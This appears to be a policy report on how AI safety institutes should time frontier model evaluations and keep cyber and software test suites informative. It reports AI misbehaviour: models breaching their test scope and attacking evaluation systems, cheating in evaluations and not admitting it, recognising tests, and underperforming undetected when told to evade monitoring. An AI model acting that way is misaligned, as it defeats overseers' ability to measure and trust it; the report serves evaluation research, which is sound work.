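Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code. It updates the report sooner if something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. It may also run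 lighter tests after releasing an updated model, or when it has reason to think the risks have changed.

The first exception is circular, because a developer can't know that a model's capabilities haven't changed without testing them. The second spares the developer's staff from writing two reports in a month, but the older model may stay on sale. Six months is also a long interval between evaluations at the current rate of progress. Calendar rules are still useful as a backstop, because they catch slow changes that nobody has reported.

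During 2026 OpenAI began to rely more on development stages to decide when to review a model's safety. In August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

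A stage rule is useful because each review comes just before more people can use the model, when somebody has to make a decision anyway. But a model can improve a great deal within one stage, so a review at the end of a four-month training run may come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory.

Rules based on measured capability respond most directly to the danger. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but points out that it doesn't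 reflect reinforcement learning. A loss rule would therefore have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold based on the speed of progress. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. An institute could use this threshold as a sign that its usual evaluation schedule has become too slow.

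Reviews at set stages of a model's development seem the best main schedule, with inexpensive capability tests between them and a calendar deadline as a backstop. A government institute can't see a company's training runs or internal stages, so its access agreements should require the developer to tell it when a model in training beats the company's previous best, and when staff start using that model.

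### How long can an institute wait?

Suppose the institute measures ability by the length of the tasks that a developer's best model can complete, and this length doubles every *D* months. If the danger threshold is *m* times today's length, the developer's best model will reach it after log₂(*m*) doublings, or *D* × log₂(*m*) months.

The next round of testing has to start early enough to leave time for the tests and for whatever the developer or government does in response. If testing and response together take *L* months, the longest safe interval *T* is:

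T ≤ D × log₂(m) − L

Suppose ability doubles every four months and the model is at a quarter of the threshold level. It needs two doublings, so it will reach the threshold in eight months. If testing takes one month and strengthening the safeguards takes four, *L* is five months and the next test must start within three months.

Now suppose that ability doubles every 2.5 months. The model reaches the threshold in five months, which is how long testing and response take, so the interval between tests would have to be zero. Periodic testing can't work at that pace, so the developer has to test during training to start work on the safeguards before the model is finished.

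The interval also shrinks as the model approaches the threshold. In the first example, the model is five months from the threshold when the second test starts. The response has to start right after that test, even though the model is still a factor of 2.4 below the threshold, so the institute needs a warning level below the threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested such "buffer thresholds" to keep developers from overshooting the actual thresholds.

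The institute can use the formula to set the warning level. If it tests every *T* months, it should start the response for any model within a factor of 2^((*T*+*L*)/*D*) of the danger threshold, because the next test would come too late. With a three-month interval and the other numbers from the first example, that factor is four.

An institute can't control how fast models improve, but it can shorten *L*. In the fast example, cutting testing and response from five months to two would allow three months between tests. Agreeing on the response in advance and having the safeguards ready could save much of that time. *L* can also grow unexpectedly, as it did when UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after the July incident. In the first example, a delay that long would cut the safe interval from three months to one.

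All these numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes steady growth across a series of new models and versions. A released model that nobody trains further improves only through better tools, better prompting and larger budgets, so its doubling time is probably longer.

### How fast are models improving?

In May 2026, UK AISI reported that its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models can complete had fallen from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, measured since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the newer figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results marked the start of a new, faster trend.

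Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, made a separate estimate with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

METR's best-known measurements are for software tasks. They track a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that time horizons doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the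 best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each rate, assuming that the model is a factor of four below a threshold and that testing and response take five months.

| Measurement | Doubling time (months) | Longest safe interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 | 14.6 |
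| Cyber tasks, UK AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 11 |
| Software tasks, METR, whole record | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Cyber tasks, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Cyber tasks, UK AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Software tasks, METR, since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Software tasks, METR, November 2026 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Annual tests would have been enough at the slowest of these rates, but even quarterly tests would come too late at the fastest. Much of the difference comes from the choice of period, since more recent periods give shorter doubling times in every series. An institute should use a recent rate because it wants to predict the next few months, not measure the average since 2019.

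Recent rates are harder to measure, however. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's results show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show it over short periods. The uncertainty ranges for some models overlap even when their abilities obviously differ.

The distance to the threshold may be a bigger source of error than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in those task times as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

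In the example with a four-month doubling time, a 10% error in that time changes the safe interval by less than a month. If the model is 2.3 times closer to the threshold than it seems, the response will finish nearly two months too late, even if the next test starts today. If it is 2.3 times further away, the institute can wait almost eight months. The institute can reduce this error in distance by timing people on the threshold tasks in the same way as on the test tasks, but it should still plan for the shorter distance.

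The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon is at the bottom of a range of similarly difficult tasks could reach the top much sooner than the average doubling time suggests.

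### Is progress speeding up?

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss suggest that AI progress is accelerating. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

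An institute can't put that number into the formula, because nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves a model's hacking ability. But developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so an institute could use it as early notice that a much stronger model is coming.

The acceleration may also be temporary. On the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the rate could fall again once OpenAI has caught up.

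In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup. The assessment drew on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

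The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

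These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027, but an institute can choose its next interval without knowing which is right. It should assume the faster rate, because the worst result of being wrong is some unnecessary tests, whereas an institute that wrongly assumes the slower rate may miss a dangerous model. It should estimate the rate separately for each skill and each leading developer, because an industry average will understate the rate at a company that has just sped up.

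### Sudden jumps

Some abilities don't grow steadily. GPT-6 Astra solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A score of zero doesn't indicate *m*, because a model that nearly succeeds and one that has no chance both score zero. The institute can reduce this problem by recording how far each attempt gets, as it does on its other ranges.

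It can also allow for a jump in the formula by replacing *m* with *m*/*j*, where *j* is the largest jump it wants to be ready for. With a doubling time of four months, a fivefold distance to the threshold and a possible twofold jump, the model could be only 5.3 months from the threshold. That leaves about ten days before the next test must start, compared with 4.3 months if the institute ignores jumps. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

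Past jumps help estimate *j*, but the next one may be larger. No fixed interval protects against a model that crosses the whole distance in one training run. For the most severe risks, the developer has to test partly trained versions and be ready to stop a run, and the institute should test every important new model before release, regardless of the schedule.

### Cheap screens and deeper tests

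An institute can't test every model version in depth, and most don't need it. In 2024, UK AISI described a pilot system with three tiers of testing, in which worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to testing at the next.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed | When they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Light | Run automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | First, to find possible concerns quickly |
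| 2: Standard | Improve prompts and tools for the model, develop new attacks, add some expert probing | 1–2 weeks | When tier 1 suggests a relevant advance on the best earlier models |
| 3: Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials with people | Several weeks | After a large jump or worrying tier 2 results |

Several weeks is optimistic for some trials with people, such as the Active Site biology trial, which took more than a year.

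Tiers save staff time, but they lengthen *L* for the most dangerous models, which have to go through all three. If the first two tiers took two weeks each and the third took six, testing such a model would take ten weeks. If a model does extremely well on the screen, the institute should skip the second tier and start the deepest tests at once.

The developer can also act before the deeper tests are finished. OpenAI's framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI first thought GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and confirmed this in its *Path to Astra* on 1 September after more evaluations. Provisional safeguards make a slow second assessment much less dangerous, though they inconvenience legitimate users if the alarm was false.

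The right threshold for a screen depends on how many false alarms the institute has the staff time to investigate. Suppose developers produce 50 new versions a year, five of which have a dangerous new ability. A screen takes two staff-days and a deep test takes 30 (all figures are invented).

| Approach | Deep tests | Staff-days | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-test everything | 50 | 1,500 | 0 |
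| Strict screen: flags 4 dangerous and 9 harmless versions | 13 | 490 | 1 |
| Lenient screen: flags 5 dangerous and 18 harmless versions | 23 | 790 | 0 |

The lenient screen uses 300 more staff-days to find one more dangerous version. That is well worth it if the version could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if it writes slightly better scam e-mails. The institute should therefore set a low bar for weapons and loss of control, where the harm from a miss may be irreversible, and a higher one for fraud. False alarms take up staff time, and too many may lead developers to stop taking the institute's warnings seriously.

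In practice, the institute doesn't know how many dangerous versions its screen misses. UK AISI called this an open scientific question in 2024. Deep-testing a few randomly chosen versions that passed would help only slowly. With the strict screen, 37 versions pass each year and one of them is dangerous, so a random check of five has about a 14% chance of finding it.

A faster check is to run the screen on models that have already had deep tests. If the screen clears a model that the deep tests found dangerous, its threshold is too high or its questions are wrong. The institute should repeat this check whenever it changes the screen, and should include recent models, because a screen that worked on last year's models may miss new ways in which this year's models succeed.

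## Why do test suites stop being informative?

Until April 2026, no AI model had completed one of UK AISI's cyber ranges. In November, OpenAI's newest model completed the hardest range the institute had built on every attempt. When every leading model passes a test, officials can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous or how much more any of them could do. A test can also stop being informative while its scores still look normal, for example because models have seen the answers, cheat, or perform below their ability.

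### Three cyber ranges

In The Last Ones, the agent attacks a small, weakly defended company network to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

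Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. By May the institute had access to a newer version of the model, which finished both ranges.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
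| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. It then spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that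 the designers left this out of Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network that experts had designed to resist attack. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The defences included a separate computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

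The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and their only instruction was to take control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

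*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No person or AI system was defending the network, so alarms went unanswered. One of Windows' own protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

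On the other hand, AISI thinks that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. The caveats are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any well-run company. But most of them don't change the fact that the range can no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra by success rate, only by the time and cost of each run. The exception is the set-up mistake, which made the range easier. Without it, the two models might have had different success rates.

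### The mathematics of saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, explains why a test loses most of its value well before every model scores 100%. In its simplest version, the chance *P* that a model succeeds at a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

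P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and at 4.6 units higher it succeeds 99% of the time.

A task's information is how much one attempt at it improves an estimate of the model's ability. It equals *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's probability of success. It is greatest at *P* = 0.5, where a small change in ability has the largest effect on the success rate. An extra unit of ability raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but one of 99% only to 99.6%. An evaluator would need a few dozen attempts by each model to detect the first change and more than a thousand to detect the second.

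The table shows how many tasks give the same precision as 100 tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Success rate | Information per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

At a 99% success rate, the institute needs about 25 times as many tasks as at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task at which the model succeeds 1% of the time is just as uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, always did, so the results showed clearly that Astra was better, but not by how much.

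GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, so AISI can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above about 78%. If the true rate were 78%, the model would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate was above 99%, AISI would need 299 successes in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run.

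Even after 299 successes, the institute would know very little about how the model would perform on a harder range. Suppose AISI builds one that is two units more difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra would solve it about 32% of the time if its true success rate on Zero Energy is 78%, and about 98% of the time if its true rate is 99.8%. Its 12 successes are compatible with either rate. The simple formula behind these estimates also assumes that every task draws on the same ability, but real models' abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests, so a range with active defenders might stop it even if the rest of the network were easy.

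Saturation also makes time horizons hard to measure. Evaluators need tasks long enough for the model's success rate to fall. AISI's longest cyber task in May would take a human expert 12 hours, and the best models succeeded at nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, it says, success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit allows a fair comparison with older models, but the published figure describes a model given one fortieth of the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its ranges. The longest tasks also have the fewest human timings, so the measuring scale is least reliable at the lengths that matter for the newest models.

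A nearly saturated test can hide a large jump in capability. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's 226 challenges with current products as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The gap was much smaller on the company's small challenges, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%.

### Answers in the training data

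A question stops measuring skill once the model has seen the answer in training, a problem known as contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions, worked solutions and discussions of them. This can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it.

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a suite without having seen the answers, and 30% of the tasks have leaked with their answers. If it remembers all the leaked answers, it scores 65%. If 60% of the tasks have leaked by the time its successor is trained, the successor scores 80% even if it is no more skilled. Officials relying on the scores would wrongly conclude that the models were improving rapidly.

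Evaluators can rarely search a developer's training data, so they look for contamination indirectly, by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known software flaws, but 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's training data could have included explanations of the older flaws, but probably not of the newest ones. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, however, so the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from contamination.

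Keeping questions private, as UK AISI does with its biology and chemistry sets, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a model runs on its developer's computers, every test sends the questions through the developer's systems, and the institute has to trust the company not to keep them for training. Institutes also publish descriptions of their tests. For example, AISI described The Last Ones in a paper that may be in later models' training data.

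Contamination does less damage to some tests than to others. A model that has memorised a dangerous laboratory procedure can pass it on to a novice just as well as one that worked it out, so a test of whether models can supply that procedure is still valid. But a memorised solution to one hacking challenge is of little use against a different system, so a high score on leaked challenges overstates the danger.

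### Faulty tasks

Some test tasks are impossible, some have the wrong answer in the answer key, and some have an easier solution than their designers intended. Nearly half of the original tasks in the airline benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used contained errors. A few such errors hardly matter while models fail most tasks for lack of skill, but they matter more as models improve.

Suppose faults make four tasks in a suite of 100 impossible. A model that solves half of the other 96 fails 52 tasks, and the faults cause four of those failures. A later model that solves 98% of the 96 fails about six tasks, and the faults still cause four of those failures. It scores about 94%, and no future model can score more than 96%. An institute that didn't know about the faults might conclude that the last few tasks were too hard for AI.

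Faults are hardest to find in the most difficult tasks. If no person or model has solved a task, a failed attempt looks the same whether the task is very hard or broken. The designer can check the intended solution, but Zero Energy doesn't have one. Its set-up mistake also made the range easier, while an impossible task makes a suite harder. An institute therefore can't correct for undiscovered faults by assuming that they all push scores in the same direction.

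A broken task can also cause worse behaviour than a hard one. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, staff had accidentally made the challenge impossible. The model kept looking for another way to get the answer, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and no information leaked, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

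### Cheating

That episode appears in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. The paper defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. Cyber tests need a careful definition because the model's task is to break into systems. For instance, an agent may attack the target but not the computer that scores the agent.

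All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some of their runs without being prompted to. AISI used a language model to flag possible cheating in each run's reasoning and actions, and checked the results against examples that people had identified. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, based on 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
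|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of its training matter more. The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

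Clear rules don't always keep agents within their task. According to OpenAI, the instructions in the evaluation that led to AISI's July incident listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. Some agents still went beyond the task.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models didn't always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their private reasoning helps, but they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

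The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. In June, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It got about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted attempts to cheat as failures. When it counted them as successes, it got more than 270 hours, far beyond the lengths its tasks can measure reliably. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, which would be about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months.

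METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes it less likely to overstate a model's ability, but it can understate it, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. METR couldn't leave out the attempts in which models cheated, because it would then have had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

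Evaluators therefore have to find the cheating before they can interpret a score. AISI says that its staff read the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and that, as far as they know, no model has cheated in them without being caught. According to NIST, CAISI has built a tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Both methods are slow for an institute that has only a few days before a release. Undetected cheating can also stay in the record for years and make every later model look like a smaller improvement than it is.

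### Models that recognise a test

A propensity test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Simulated companies and websites contain small mistakes, and the temptations in them can be too convenient to believe. Better models notice more of these clues, so a scenario that convinced last year's models may not convince newer ones.

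Suppose a well-behaved model passes a propensity test 95% of the time. A badly behaved model passes 40% of the time if it takes the situation to be real, and 95% of the time if it recognises the test. Before the test, an institute thinks the model is equally likely to be well or badly behaved. The table uses these invented figures to show how much a pass should change that estimate.

| How often a badly behaved model recognises the test | Chance that a model that passes is well behaved |
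|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| Half the time | 58% |
| Always | 50% |

The institute learns nothing from the pass in the last row. A failure is still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test it might have recognised could well do the same elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

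There is good evidence that models are recognising tests more often. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. It also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than its transcripts show. This is why Apollo Research put little weight on the model's good results.

It is much harder to find out whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of the test. The test scores would be the same in both cases,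 but an institute could safely relax its monitoring only if better training explained the improvement.

Capability tests are affected less when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that knows Zero Energy is a simulation still has to break into it. Recognizing the test affects a capability score mainly if it leads the model to hold back.

### Models that underperform

When a model doesn't try its best, its results can look the same as a lack of ability. Suppose evaluators give a model two matched sets of coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. The model completes 40% of the safety tasks and 60% of the capabilities tasks (hypothetical figures), and doesn't say that it is doing less on the safety tasks.

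An institute that ran only the safety version would underestimate the model's capability by a third. It would not be able to detect the error from the 40% score alone.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The result doesn't show that the model tends to do this unprompted, but it means an institute can't rule out underperformance just because monitors found nothing.

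The possibility that a model is holding back casts doubt only on its failures. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times, so it must be able to solve it. If it fails on AISI's next range, AISI will have to consider whether the range was too difficult or the model held back, and will have no earlier score on that range for comparison.

### Signs that a test is failing

An institute can check the condition of a suite by counting the tasks that the newest model completes 20% to 80% of the time, since these provide most of the information. A suite with 60 such tasks out of 100 is still useful. If only five are in that range, differences between the best models depend almost entirely on those five, even if the average score is still 70%. The average can stay moderate for a long time if half the tasks have become trivial and the rest are impossible or broken.

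Models from different developers tend to have different weaknesses, so if they all fail the same tasks, staff should check whether those tasks can be solved at all. If a model suddenly solves one of them while failing several easier tasks, staff should check for a leaked answer or a shortcut.

A ranking that changes after a small adjustment to how the models are run is another warning sign. The American defence contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they broke into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that cheap software for running the models then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. The original ranking may have been correct for models without that software, but it was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weaker ones.

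Evaluators can also check a test by making changes that should not affect the score. If the score drops when they describe the same task as safety research, or rises when they use last year's questions instead of new ones, the test is measuring something besides ability.

Partial progress gives the earliest sign of saturation. Before April, no model had completed The Last Ones, so an institute that recorded only complete attacks would have had no warning. But Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average. Zero Energy took five months to build, so an institute that waits until models start finishing its hardest range before building the next one may be left with nothing suitable to run.

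## How can a test suite be kept current?

Models keep improving while an institute builds harder tests, so it has to aim well beyond what they can do today.

### Harder tasks held in reserve

Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and a new set of tasks takes five months to build. By the time the set is ready, models can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as when work began. To keep the new tasks difficult for another year, the institute has to aim 17 months ahead, at tasks about 19 times as long as today's models can manage. If the best models can now do ten hours of human work, the new tasks should take a person about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. (These numbers are illustrative.)

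METR aimed less far ahead when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The enlarged suite was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Very long tasks take a lot of work to check as well as to build. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Timing one expert on a 190-hour task would take five working weeks.

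A cheaper approach is to build one environment with several levels of difficulty. A cyber range might start with no monitoring, then add automatic alarms, and finally people who respond to them. The institute pays for most of the network once and can switch to the next level in a day. Irregular had several levels, and its larger challenges could still measure GPT-6 Astra's progress when many of the small ones no longer could.

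### Secret tasks

Secret tasks reduce the risk that models have seen the answers in training. UK AISI commissioned its own hacking challenges before it began adapting public ones, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of its staff, Ghanem (2025). People play public challenges as a sport and often post their solutions online. But because hundreds of people have tried a public challenge, evaluators know how hard it is for humans without paying anyone. The institute had to find people to attempt the challenges it commissioned.

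Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faulty tasks, and tasks can still leak through developers' computers. The institute can check for leaks by writing 200 tasks and randomly assigning half to routine use and half to a locked set, so that the two sets are about equally hard. If a model solves 80% of the routine tasks and 65% of the locked ones, a leak is a likely explanation, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. With 25 tasks in each set, chance alone would produce it nearly a quarter of the time.

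Running the locked set also exposes its questions, so the institute should use it rarely and replace it after each use. Open-weight models are an exception, because the institute can run them on its own computers without showing the questions to anyone.

### Tasks from recent events

Evaluators can also write tasks about events too recent to be in a model's training data. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known software flaws. It worried that models had already seen material about the older flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI published the scores in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

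| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| Version with flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score on the original test. It scored seven times as high as its predecessor on the new version but was still well below the maximum, so the new version is much more useful for comparing the two models and their successors.

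Both models scored more than 60 points lower on the new version. To find out how much of that drop comes from contamination and how much from harder flaws, an evaluator could test both versions on a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. Neither set could have been in that model's training data, so if it also scores much lower on the new one, the new flaws are harder. It is difficult to find a model that is old enough and can still exploit some of the flaws.

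A test made from recent events is usually small. If each of the 20 flaws counted as one independent attempt, a score of 39% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 60%. The institute can't get additional serious flaws on demand. The test also starts to go out of date as soon as people publish explanations of the flaws, so someone has to rebuild it every few months. The same method would work for fraud, using scams that police first recorded last month.

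During the test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers. An institute should agree on a procedure for such reports before it runs the test.

### Tasks with no fixed ceiling

Some tasks have no maximum score. An evaluator could give an agent a fixed budget and count the previously unknown flaws it finds in real software, or measure how much faster it can make a program run. Time and cost can also distinguish between models that all finish a task, as they did on UK AISI's Zero Energy range.

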